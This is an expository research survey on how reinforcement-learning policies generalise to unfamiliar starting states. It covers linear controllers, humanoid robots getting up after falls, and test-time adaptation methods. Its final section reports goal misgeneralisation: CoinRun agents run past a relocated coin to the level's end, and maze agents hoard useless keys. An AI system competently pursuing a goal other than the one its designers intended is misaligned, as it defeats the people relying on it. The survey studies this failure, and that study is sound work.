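At p = q = 1, its slope is 2p(1 + q²) = 4 with respect to p and 2p²q = 2 with respect to q. One step of size 1/4 therefore lowers p from 1 to 0 and q from 1 to 1/2. The controller now sends e₁ to zero, as it was trained to do, and e₂ to half of e₁. The optimality measure is (1/2)² = 0.25, although no training episode started at e₂. The baseline, with p = 0 and q = 1, has a measure of 1.

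The cost formula also explains why the correction at e₂ stops halfway. Once p is 0, the training cost is 1 whatever q is, so the slope with respect to q is zero and further training doesn't change the controller.

The outcome also depends on the step size. If the steps are very small, q has fallen only to about 0.75 by the time p reaches zero, and the optimality measure is about 0.57. The two controllers have the same system, training start and final training cost, but one handles e₂ much better.

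### Longer cycles

Proposition 2 extends the swap to D directions. The "shift" system moves e₁ to e₂, e₂ to e₃ and so on, and finally e_D back to e₁, so an uncontrolled episode from e₁ passes through every direction in turn. Razin and colleagues assume that H is a multiple of D and set the step size to 1/(H²/D + H). A single step then solves the training start, and both measures, relative to the baseline, are at most

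4(D−1)²/(H+D)²

For D = 5, this bound is 0.64 at H = 5 and about 0.026 at H = 45. It tends to zero as the horizon grows.

The bound is loose for the optimality measure, whose exact value in the proof is 0.30 at H = 5 and 0.012 at H = 45. At H = 5, the trained controller leaves 20% of the state after one step from e₂, 40% from e₃, 60% from e₄ and 80% from e₅. The system reaches e₅ last, when an error has the least time left to add to the cost, so the gradient corrects errors there least. With a longer horizon, the system goes round the cycle more times, which makes these differences small relative to the total.

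Long horizons can make training unstable. With D = 5, Razin and colleagues could not train controllers consistently once the horizon was much longer than 8, so the figure for H = 45 is theoretical.

The cost function can also affect how well the controller handles new starting states. If the cost depends only on the first component of the state, an error in any direction of the cycle adds to the cost when the state returns to e₁. Training then corrects all D directions equally, and one step of the right size produces a controller that is optimal from every starting state, even at a short horizon. Sending the state to zero immediately is optimal under both cost functions, so training on two objectives with the same optimal controller can still generalize differently to unseen starting states.

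Experience with supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, would suggest a different result. In linear regression with too few examples, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Here the controller with the smallest norm that fits the training starts is the baseline, which does nothing for new starts. In the swap example, the baseline's squared norm is 1, while policy gradient finds a controller with a squared norm of 1.25.

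### Systems drawn at random

The identity and the shift are extreme cases. For a more typical A, Razin and colleagues draw every entry independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. With probability 1, the first D states of an uncontrolled episode, x₀, Ax₀, ..., Aᴰ⁻¹x₀, then span the whole space, so a long enough episode explores every direction.

Theorem 1 concerns a single gradient step from K = 0 with a horizon of at least 2. On average over the random systems, the step lowers the optimality measure to at most

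1 − η·H(H−1)/D

times the baseline's. A second part of the theorem gives a similar guarantee with high probability when D is large enough.

The theorem establishes that random systems help with new starting states, but not how much they help. The improvement it guarantees is extremely small. It requires the step size η to be at most 1/(4DH(H−1)·(4H−1)!!), where (4H−1)!! is the product of all odd numbers up to 4H−1. At D = H = 5 this product is about 655 million, and the largest permitted step guarantees an improvement of about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. The high-probability version needs more than 12,000 dimensions for 90% confidence even at a horizon of 2. Razin and colleagues list these requirements among the theorem's limits, along with its restriction to the first step, the optimality measure and normally distributed systems.

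Their experiments found much larger effects. They trained controllers for identity, shift and random systems with D = H = 5, using 20 random seeds and 100,000 gradient steps per run. They used the first few of the starting states e₁ to e₅ for training and the rest for testing. The median training cost came within 10⁻⁸ of its minimum for every type of system, so the controllers were practically equal on the training states.

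On the new starts, the identity system did no better than the baseline. The shift and random systems improved on it substantially but not completely, and raising the horizon to 8 increased the improvement. Since the training method and starts were the same and only A differed, this comparison is good evidence that the system's own motion made the difference. The theory does not explain why random systems often did worse than the shift, or why systems in which B and the cost were also random did clearly better than those with only a random A. Razin and colleagues leave both questions open.

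### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues then replaced the linear controller with a small neural network and the linear system with two simulated machines. An untrained network produces outputs near zero, so both machines fall at first. If the linear theory carries over, this early falling should prepare the controllers for starting states lower than those used in training.

In the first task, a motor has to bring a pendulum upright and hold it there. Training used two starting states, each about 29 degrees from upright. The tests started the pendulum hanging straight down, 45 degrees to either side of that, and horizontal on either side. From all five, the controller brought the pendulum to within about 2.5 degrees of upright, almost at rest.

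To check that good performance on the training starts did not by itself force this result, Razin and colleagues trained a second controller to fail on the test starts. It had the usual objective on the training starts, but its target on the test starts was a hanging pendulum. It balanced the pendulum as well as the first controller did from the two training starts and left it hanging from the other five. A controller could therefore do well on the training starts and still fail elsewhere, and ordinary policy gradient happened to find the better solution.

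The second task was to fly a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, to a height of 1 metre and hover there. Its state consists of 12 numbers describing its position, tilt and their rates of change. The seven training runs started at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, and the five test runs started at 0.5 metres. In this simulation, a controller output of zero runs the motors at half speed, which supports only about 56% of the drone's weight, so the untrained drone sinks.

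Razin and colleagues describe the results for lower starts as near-perfect, based on the cost measure, but the final states varied more. Three of the five flights ended within 4 centimetres of the target height and one ended 12 centimetres below it. The fifth ended at 0.5 metres, tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at 3.2 metres per second. It had started 25 centimetres to one side of the centre, and the flight from the mirror-image start on the other side succeeded. When they repeated the experiment with additional, lower test starts, the controller failed from two different starts at 0.5 metres. From 0.25 metres, all five flights were still descending at more than 1 metre per second when the episode ended after one second.

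The cost measure partly hides such failures because it weights a squared error in speed or tilt only a hundredth as much as one in position, so a drone that flies past the target fast can still score well.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Razin and colleagues trained on the target itself and four starts half a metre to each side at a height of 0.5 metres, then tested starts at other horizontal distances, up to 1.25 metres out. All five flights ended within 20 centimetres of the target, though several drones were still moving fast. Falling does not carry a drone sideways to these positions, so the untrained system's visits do not explain the result in any simple way. Razin and colleagues conclude that the field still needs a quantitative measure of exploration for non-linear systems.

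The pendulum raises a similar difficulty. When it falls from a training start, it passes the bottom at about 6 radians per second, but the test starts it there at rest. A neural network also applies what it learned in one state to similar states, which could help with new starts whether or not the system explores. A pendulum without gravity, which would stay where it was put until the controller moved it, would help separate the two explanations. The linear experiments include such a comparison, but the neural ones do not.

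### Choosing where to train

When only a few training starts are possible, the analysis suggests picking those that together take the system through the most different directions. Suppose that A swaps e₁ with e₂ and e₃ with e₄. Training from e₁ and e₂ solves those two starts completely but does not improve control from e₃ or e₄. Training from e₁ and e₃ solves two starts and partly corrects the other two. Two starts that look very different can therefore be redundant if the system soon moves from one to the other.

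Razin and colleagues offer no practical method for finding such starts, but hope that others will develop some. In a known linear system, an engineer can calculate the uncontrolled path from each candidate start and count the directions it covers. In a robot simulator, the engineer could run the untrained policy from each candidate and record where the robot goes, though the sideways flights suggest that this would be only a rough guide.

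The agent can also create its own starting states. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes Explore-Go, a method that begins every training episode with a phase of pure exploration. Ordinary training then starts from the state where that phase ends, so nobody has to know in advance which states the agent can reach. The earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go*, reports better results on new tasks in some environments but not in others. In the others, the exploration phase may have been too short to reach interesting new starting states, in which case its steps would have been wasted.

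### Noise, sampling and contact

The theory assumes a system without noise. Noise in every direction would move even the identity system's state along e₂, so it might help the controller handle new starting states while making training less precise. The theory also assumes exact gradients, calculated from a known model. Much of reinforcement learning instead estimates gradients from trial runs with randomised actions, which also provide exploration. Razin and colleagues leave sampled gradients to future work.

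The linear systems and the two simulated machines also leave out contact, which suddenly changes a robot's dynamics when it grasps a cup or puts a foot on the ground. The linear theory assumes as many independent controls as state variables. The pendulum has one control for two state variables and the quadcopter has four for twelve, so the theorems do not apply to them, even as an approximation near their targets.

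The closest work from 2025 and 2026 addresses related questions. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) studies how randomly initialised networks move through a system before training, the behaviour that made the pendulum and the drone fall. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, prove that policy gradient can train a simple neural controller to the optimum with high probability, while keeping the system stable throughout. However, their state is a single number, so there are no perpendicular directions for training to miss.

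A more similar result concerns controllers inferred from an expert's actions instead of trained on a cost. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers an observer who knows the form of the expert's objective but not all its numbers. Any objective that fits the observed actions also correctly predicts the expert's first action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states (all their weighted combinations with weights that add up to 1). If the objective has no linear terms, this extends to all linear combinations. In the swap example, by contrast, policy gradient visited e₂ but corrected the control there only halfway. An expert's action at e₂ would have shown the right control, whereas the training cost gave no more information about e₂ once the controller had solved e₁.

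## Robots that start in unfamiliar situations

The linear theory leaves out contact, but a humanoid robot that has fallen over may be touching the ground with its back, hips, elbows and heels at once. It can land in many positions, and falls are common. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, where 26 of 46 trials included a fall and 25 of those falls required human help. The goal is to stand up whatever the position, so landing in an unfamiliar one is an initial-state shift.

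Engineers can train the policy from so many starting situations that a new one resembles one from training, or they can let the robot recover and adapt after deployment.

### Generating thousands of falls

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, prepare the robot in advance, as He and colleagues do. Both groups use the Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. They train policies in simulation with PPO and run them on the real robot with no further learning. The policies receive joint positions and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, and a short history of these readings, but no camera images.

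To create starting poses, He and colleagues randomise the joint angles of a standard lying pose, drop the simulated robot from half a metre and run the simulation for ten seconds so that tangled limbs separate. This gives them 20,000 poses face up and 20,000 face down. They train on half of each set and test on the other half.

Huang and colleagues mainly vary the surroundings. They scale the joint angles by at most 10% and shift them by at most 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. Most of the variety comes from four kinds of terrain: flat ground, a gentle slope, and two that support the trunk, a platform 20 to 92 centimetres high and a leaning wall. The robot therefore learns to rise from something like a chair as well as from the floor. Both groups widen the initial-state distribution μ, though the other group does so by varying the shape of the body.

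### Learning to stand in stages

Training from varied starting positions helps little if the robot never learns to stand up from them. Random movements almost never lift a humanoid that is lying down, and its torso may have to tilt down for some time before it can rise, so a reward for height gives poor guidance at first.

He and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the first, the robot starts from one standard lying pose, with some standing poses mixed in to speed up learning. The simulation uses a simplified body shape and places few limits on how violently the robot moves. The robot is rewarded for raising its body and head, holding its trunk upright, standing on both feet, increasing the force through its feet, and moving its left and right sides similarly. The resulting motion brings the robot to its feet in less than a second, which would be unsafe on a real robot.

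In the second stage, He and colleagues slow this motion to last eight seconds and train a new policy to follow it. The policy starts from the random poses on flat, rough and sloping ground, with an accurate body shape. Its reward depends on how closely it tracks the slowed motion, with penalties for high torque, high speed and jerky movement. The training reward therefore changes between stages, while the user's objective is still a standing robot. A policy trained in a single stage, with all the poses and penalties from the beginning, never learned to stand.

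A robot lying face down gets up using two policies. One rolls it onto its back and is trained with a first-stage reward for turning the body face up. The other makes the robot stand.

Huang and colleagues train in one stage but give the simulated robot temporary help. Once its trunk is nearly vertical, an upward force of 200 newtons, a little under 60% of its weight, pulls on its base. Whenever the head reaches a target height by the end of an episode, the force drops by 20 newtons, until the robot has to stand unaided. Each time, the limit on the size of the robot's actions also tightens, so that it can explore with large movements early on but must move more gently later. Without the pull, the robot learned to stand only from the platform, where it did not have to get from lying to kneeling.

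The reward has four groups of terms, which cover the task (a high head and an upright body), the style of movement, smooth and economical control, and standing still after getting up. The height of the robot's base determines which terms apply. The robot is righting itself below 45 centimetres, rising between 45 and 65, and standing above 65.

Huang and colleagues give each group of reward terms its own critic, a network that estimates future reward. They use each critic's estimates to calculate how much better an action turned out than expected. They then rescale these numbers to a common spread and add them with fixed weights, so that no group dominates merely because its rewards are large. With a single critic and the same reward terms, the success rate was zero on all four terrains.

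### Success by pose and terrain

He et al. compare their full method with a version trained from only one lying pose. They trained both versions on varied ground and tested them on the same unseen poses in simulation.

| Task in simulation | Trained from many poses | Trained from one pose |
|---|---|---|
| Stand up from face up | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Roll from face down to face up | 94.4% | 37.3% |
| Stand up from face down | 92.1% | 30.3% |

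Only the one-pose policy faces an initial-state shift in this test. The many-pose policy was not trained on the exact test poses, but they come from the same generator as its training poses. The table therefore shows how much training from a single pose hurts performance, and how well training from many poses works when the designers have guessed the distribution of falls correctly. It does not show what happens after a fall that the generator would never produce.

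On the real robot, He and colleagues also varied the ground, testing on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope of about 10 degrees and a snowfield. Across all six terrains, the robot stood up from its back in 78.3% of attempts and rolled over in 98.3%. With the manufacturer's controller, which replays a hand-designed motion, it stood up from its back in 41.7% of attempts. That controller has no motion for a robot lying on its front.

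The manufacturer's controller worked on firm, flat concrete. Under that controller, the robot's arms could catch between bumps on brick and tiles, and the robot could not get into a squat on the slope and slipped on snow. Under the learned policy, the robot sometimes lifted its body on the slope and then fell because a foot was at a bad angle, and it also slipped on snow. The ground contributed at least as much to these failures as the starting pose did, so they partly reflect a dynamics shift.

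When He and colleagues kept the simplified body shape in the second stage of training, the policy stood up in 94% of simulated tests with the accurate shape but failed all five attempts with a real robot on a flat floor. They suspect the real robot touched the ground in ways the policy had not learned to handle.

Huang and colleagues report results for each terrain. The last column is for a version without a smoothing term, a term that keeps the policy's outputs similar when consecutive states are similar.

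| Start | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, no smoothing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 99.5% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Platform | 99.8% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Wall | 94.2% | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Slope | about 98% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The simulated figures come from 1,250 episodes per terrain, whereas the real ones come from five attempts. A policy that succeeded only 60% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. The combined result of 20 successes in 20 attempts is stronger evidence, but the real scenes were chosen to match the training terrains.

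Outdoors, the robot also stood up on grass, on stone roads and from a position leaning against a tree. Some attempts to rise from a seat failed because the robot hit things around it, which a policy with no camera cannot avoid. Another test cut the motors' torque to zero at random moments. The robot stood up in all three attempts when this happened 15% of the time, and in none of three at 20%.

In the clearest success from a new pose, which is reported only briefly, policies that had learned to stand from face-down positions could also stand from lying on one side, without any adjustment. A robot may roll through such positions while getting up from its front. If so, the explanation would be similar to the one for the linear controller, which improved in states that it passed through during training. This is a guess, though, and as with the pendulum, the network may simply treat similar states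 alike.

He et al. also show simulated robots getting up from stairs and from a wall. They report that training converged about four times faster from these positions than from lying down, so the robots had evidently practised getting up from them.

### What wider preparation costs

In theory, a single policy can be optimal from every starting state, as the first section explains, but training one can be difficult. When Huang and colleagues trained from face-up and face-down poses together, performance got worse. They attributed this to interference between the two kinds of experience. The movements differ greatly, and the face-down poses needed tighter limits on the hip joints to prevent violent motion. The problem did not arise for He and colleagues, who trained separate policies for rolling over and standing up.

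The coverage bound helps explain the trade-off. Adding starts can lower the ratio μ′/μ, but training regret rises if the network learns each start less well. The single-stage failure is an extreme case, in which a policy trained from varied poses could not stand up from any of them.

Both groups also ended up with slower movements than the simulated robot could perform. He and colleagues tried stretching the standing motion by a factor of four, which led to high torques and joint speeds, and by a factor of ten, which prevented training from converging. Huang and colleagues found that slower standing was smoother on every terrain but used more energy. This caution comes from the need to protect the hardware, however, and not from the range of starting poses. In He and colleagues' simulations, the policy that trained from many poses moved more smoothly than the one-pose policy and used about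 a third less energy. (The one-pose policy failed more often, and a robot that struggles on the floor may waste a lot of energy, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

### One attempt and no resets

No generator of starting poses will cover every situation a robot might meet. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study how a robot can handle a new situation on its own. In their setting, called single-life reinforcement learning, the agent has data from a related environment and gets one long attempt at a task it knows, without human intervention or resets. Their example is a rescue robot that must fetch an object from a building it knew before the building collapsed.

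The obvious approach, continuing ordinary training during the attempt, can fail because there are no longer regular resets to return the agent to familiar states. An agent that strays from its earlier data then has to rely on value estimates for states it has no data on. If some of these estimates are too high, the agent may move further into unfamiliar states and wander there indefinitely.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), adds a reward for returning to useful states in the earlier data. It repeats four operations at every step:

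1. Take an action and store the new state and the task reward.
2. Update a classifier that estimates q(s), the probability that state s comes from the earlier data and not from the current attempt.
3. Add a bonus of −log(1 − q(s)) to the task reward.
4. Update the policy and its value estimates on old and new data together, using this combined reward.

A state that looks unfamiliar, with q = 0.1, earns a bonus of about 0.1, while a familiar one with q = 0.9 earns 2.3. But familiarity alone could lead the agent back to states where it once wandered about uselessly. While training the classifier, QWALE therefore weights each earlier example by

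w = exp(Q(s, a) − b)

where Q(s, a) is a return estimate learned before the attempt and b is the same estimate for the agent's most recent state and action. Chen and colleagues rescale Q to lie between 0 and 1, so the most valuable examples count up to e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the least valuable ones.

The combined effect is easiest to see for an ideal classifier. Let p be how common a state is in the earlier data and c how common it is in the current attempt. The classifier's loss is lowest at q = wp/(wp + c), and substituting this into the bonus gives

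−log(1 − q) = log(1 + wp/c)

The bonus is large for states that were common and valuable in the earlier data. It shrinks if the agent stays there, because c then grows. In states absent from the earlier data, p is zero and so is the bonus. An agent in such a state has to be guided back to familiar ones by the learned value estimates, which carry later bonuses back to earlier states, and by the output of a real classifier, which tends to change gradually between known and unknown states.

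Chen and colleagues ran four simulated tests. In the tabletop test, which is the purest initial-state shift, a gripper has to bring a mug to a coaster. The mug always started in the same place in the earlier data but starts somewhere new in the test. In the kitchen test, a microwave and a cabinet are both open, but in the earlier data, the robot only closed one or the other. The other two tests add a strong wind, which is a dynamics shift, and hurdles in the path of a running robot.

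Each method had ten attempts per test, with a limit of 200,000 steps. The table compares QWALE with continued training using soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that QWALE builds on. It also includes the better of two versions of GAIL, an imitation method that uses a similar classifier but no value weights.

| Test | QWALE | Better GAIL version | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in a new place | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
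| Wind | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Hurdles | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two open doors | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The pull towards earlier data clearly helped in the wind, but the evidence that it helped with the displaced mug is weaker. With the mug, QWALE needed 44,400 steps on average and continued training needed 123,700, counting each failure as 200,000 steps. Chen and colleagues write that QWALE had the lowest median in all four tests, but in their mug results the median was 8,900 steps for QWALE and 2,400 for one version of GAIL. That version failed in three of its ten attempts and QWALE in one of its ten. With so few attempts, which of the two ranks higher could easily be due to chance.

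These attempts are also long for a physical robot. At 50 actions per second, the rate of the humanoid policies, 200,000 steps take more than an hour. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes mistakes such as breaking an arm or falling down the stairs.

### Updating the vision network without a reward

QWALE still receives the task reward, even if only at the end. A robot in a home often receives no reward, because measuring success there would take extra sensors and engineering. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) instead use a training signal that the robot can produce from its own experience.

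The policy network has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a list of features, and a control head, which turns the features into an action. A second head receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action the robot took between them. The robot has a record of its actions, so it can check the prediction without help. For continuous actions, the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual action.

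In training, the network learns to collect reward and to predict actions at the same time. After deployment, the robot no longer receives a reward, but it can still measure its prediction error. At every step, it acts, sees the result and makes one small update to the encoder and the prediction head to reduce that error. The control head does not change. If a patterned tablecloth disrupts the encoder's features, the updates may restore them to a form that the control head can use.

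Hansen and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm that had to push a cube onto a red disc. Each method had 25 attempts per condition. The fairest comparison is with the same network after the same training but without updates during deployment:

| Condition | No updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 92% | 100% |
| Patterned tablecloth | 64% | 88% |
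| Moving disco lights | 72% | 84% |

The gain on the tablecloth was six more successes in 25 attempts. The cloth changes the scene's appearance, which Wibowo and colleagues count as part of the initial state, but it also changes the dynamics by increasing friction. Training had already randomised the positions of the arm, cube and target, so the experiment tests an unfamiliar scene much more than an unfamiliar pose. In a simulation where only the arm's mounting point moved, which is closer to a changed pose, the updates made no real difference (86% without them and 84% with them).

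The method depends on a suitable prediction task. In a maze game, Hansen and colleagues had the network predict how far they had rotated an image, and updates during deployment raised the score under new lighting from −84 to 312. When the network predicted actions instead, the updates lowered that score from 239 to −460. Reducing the prediction error helps only if it improves features that the controller needs. Hansen and colleagues leave the automatic choice of a prediction task to future work.

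They also compare adaptation with domain randomisation, varying the simulation during training in the hope of covering the real world. This is the visual counterpart of dropping a humanoid in 20,000 poses, and their experiments show its drawbacks more directly than the humanoid work does. In the maze, training with varied textures took twice as many episodes to converge. In a set of simulated control tasks, training on the full range of test colours did not converge at all, so they had to use a narrower range. Even with the narrower range, adaptation beat randomisation in six of nine tasks with new colours. In one task, spinning an object with a finger, randomisation lowered the return from 626 to 465, while adaptation achieved 803.

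### Reducing uncertainty about actions

*Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of a policy that learns from fixed recordings and then meets states outside them. The method treats uncertainty about the next action as a sign of this problem and adjusts the policy to reduce that uncertainty. It needs neither a reward nor a second prediction task.

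For a choice between separate actions, the measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. For continuous actions, Xu and colleagues base the measure on the normal distribution that the policy network produces.

Two restrictions keep the policy from changing too much. One limits its KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the original policy. The other allows updates only to the layer-normalisation parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. On recordings of an expert policy for a simulated one-legged hopper, the method achieved a return 13.6% higher than conservative Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings. Xu and colleagues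 highlight this gain, but it comes from one task, and we can't tell from it how the method would cope with a new starting pose on a real robot.

Reducing entropy can also reinforce a wrong action. A version of the corridor policy might go left from cell 1, into the wall, with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. It would eventually reach the goal by chance. Reducing its entropy in that state would make left more probable, so it would push against the wall more often. The method can therefore help only where the policy's most probable action is mostly correct but not probable enough, or where updates in one state happen to improve the choice in another.

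A model can also lower its entropy without learning anything useful. *ZeroSiam*, a paper on image recognition and language models, describes this kind of collapse. For instance, an image classifier could give the same confident answer to every picture. The limit on KL divergence guards against this, but it also restricts how far the policy can move when the original was badly wrong.

### If the objective changes too

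All of these methods work without a new reward signal because they are designed for cases where the user still wants what the training reward described, so none of them can detect that the user wants something else.

Suppose a technician wants the fallen humanoid to stay on the floor for a repair. Its joint readings and tilt are the same as after any other fall, so the policy will make it stand up. Or suppose the robot arm's user now wants the cube on a blue disc, while the red disc is still on the table. The arm pushes the cube to the red disc, and the second head predicts the arm's actions accurately, so the error is too small to change the encoder much. Hansen and colleagues suggest that their updates remain stable over long runs partly because "we are not learning a new task". With the entropy method, the policy could become more certain about pushing the cube to the wrong place.

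QWALE is a partial exception, since it would receive a changed task reward. But if the agent is rewarded only on success, a long run of zeros could mean either that it has not reached the goal yet or that the goal has moved, and QWALE has no test to distinguish these cases. Its bonus also keeps drawing the agent towards the old goal, because it uses return estimates from the old task. Chen and colleagues assume that the reward is unchanged and leave changed rewards to future research.

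The later *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward during deployment again. It adapts vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, by rewarding the policy at each step for progress on the task. It reports higher success in unfamiliar scenes, both simulated and real. The reward can indicate that a robot is getting no closer to the plate it was told to reach. But if the user now wants the mug and nobody has changed the instruction, the robot will still be rewarded for progress towards the plate.

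## A changed game level that reveals a wrongly learned goal

A robot may keep reaching for the plate after its user has started wanting the mug. A policy can also pursue the wrong goal when nobody has changed the objective. The standard example uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels after training. The player's character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Touching the coin ends the level and gives the only reward. Touching an obstacle ends the level with no reward.

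Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles and took the coin if it was in the way, but often ran past it to the end of the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the same paper. The policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

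### The same reward rule in a different layout

By the definitions in the first section, moving the coin is an initial-state shift, because it changes an episode's starting layout but not the reward rule. A user watching a video of the agent running past the coin would call it a failure whether or not the coin had been moved.

To someone who doesn't know the rules, though, the agent seems to be trying to reach the far wall, because it skilfully crosses a difficult level and ends up there.

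The training data fit that task equally well. Compare the actual reward with one for reaching the end of the level:

| Level | What the agent does | Reward for the coin | Reward for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Reaches the end | 1 | 1 |
| Coin at the end | Hits an obstacle | 0 | 0 |
| Coin halfway | Runs past it to the end | 0 | 1 |
| Coin halfway | Takes it | 1 | 0 |

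Only the levels in the last two rows distinguish the two rewards, and training included no such levels. More levels of the old kind would not have helped. As with the linear controller, many policies fit the training data, and the implicit bias of the training method determines which one the agent learns. Koch and colleagues suspect that this bias favoured running right because it is simple in terms of actions. They concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level, but they regard this ambiguity as the central problem.

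### How often the agent misses the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped, without using any information from the screen, got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent therefore probably got most of its coins just because they lay on its route. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

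In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues checked this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent, trained with a different algorithm, earned nearly the same reward as when it could see the coin, so it relied little on seeing it.

To see how much variety would fix the problem, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. They counted runs that reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which the agent died or got stuck. Fewer runs reached the end without the coin as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose, and even 2% cut such runs to roughly a third.

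The agent had little incentive to change. When 2% of training levels are random, an agent that misses the coin in 41% of random levels, as Armstrong's did, loses the reward in about 0.8% of all training levels.

Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to learn to fetch them from any position at test time. The fallen humanoids needed practice in a wide range of poses because each pose may require different movements. But the CoinRun agent could already move well, so it needed only a few informative levels to learn what to move towards.

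### Collecting keys that open nothing

The intended goal and the wrong one coincide perfectly during training in CoinRun, but only partly in Keys and Chests, another environment that Koch and colleagues tested. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and earns a reward each time it uses up a key to open a chest. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so it makes sense to pick up every key.

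The test mazes have twice as many keys as chests. The agent goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest, although half of them are useless. Occasionally it spends the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it already has. The reward rule is again the same, but the starting layout has changed. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because collecting them is a less sparse objective than opening chests.

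### Telling a capability failure from a goal failure

In a capability failure, the policy's skills break down in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues give an example from CoinRun in which a change in contrast corrupts the image the agent sees. In a goal failure, the policy keeps its skills, which can make the outcome worse.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and scored far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the penalties it received. A policy can't benefit from evidence about its mistakes after deployment unless it has learned to use that evidence.

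An evaluator can't tell from a low score alone which kind of failure occurred, and has to watch the agent and look for another task it performs well. In the randomly selected clips on the page *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges monsters, reaches the end of the level and stays there until time runs out. It would score well on a reward for reaching the end, whereas an agent with a corrupted view would probably score badly on that too.

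Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether the agent could learn to perform the task well with little further training, relative to training from scratch. If it could not, they classify the error as a capability failure.

Koch and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares how probable the agent's path is under policies that head for some goal with how probable it is under simple reactive rules. The test's estimated probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random away from a memorised route. These were scripted paths on a small grid, however, and Koch and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

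*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, which people can read. The policy learned to reach a goal that was always in the same corner, with lava always in the same place. People could see from the tree, before any test, that the policy had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The work presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but the case is hard to classify. An agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing a different goal, so by Shah and colleagues' criteria this looks more like a capability failure.

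### Whether the agent has a goal at all

One can object that calling it a "goal" reads too much into this behaviour. The crude program got nearly as many coins as the trained agent, and nobody would say that the program wanted to reach the end of the level. Perhaps the trained agent has only a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way.

An experiment by Koch and colleagues partly supports this objection. They let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Its critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to states just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to these values. The critic therefore learned to value reaching the end, but the agent's behaviour is better described as moving right.

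Both research groups reply that they define a goal by behaviour. For Koch and colleagues, an agent has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict what it will do. Neither group assumes that the network represents the goal or desires it. On this view, the wall experiment replaces one description of the agent's goal with a more accurate one.

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in randomly generated mazes, always with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to that corner. A habit of moving in one direction doesn't explain this result either, because a route through a maze usually includes turns away from its destination.

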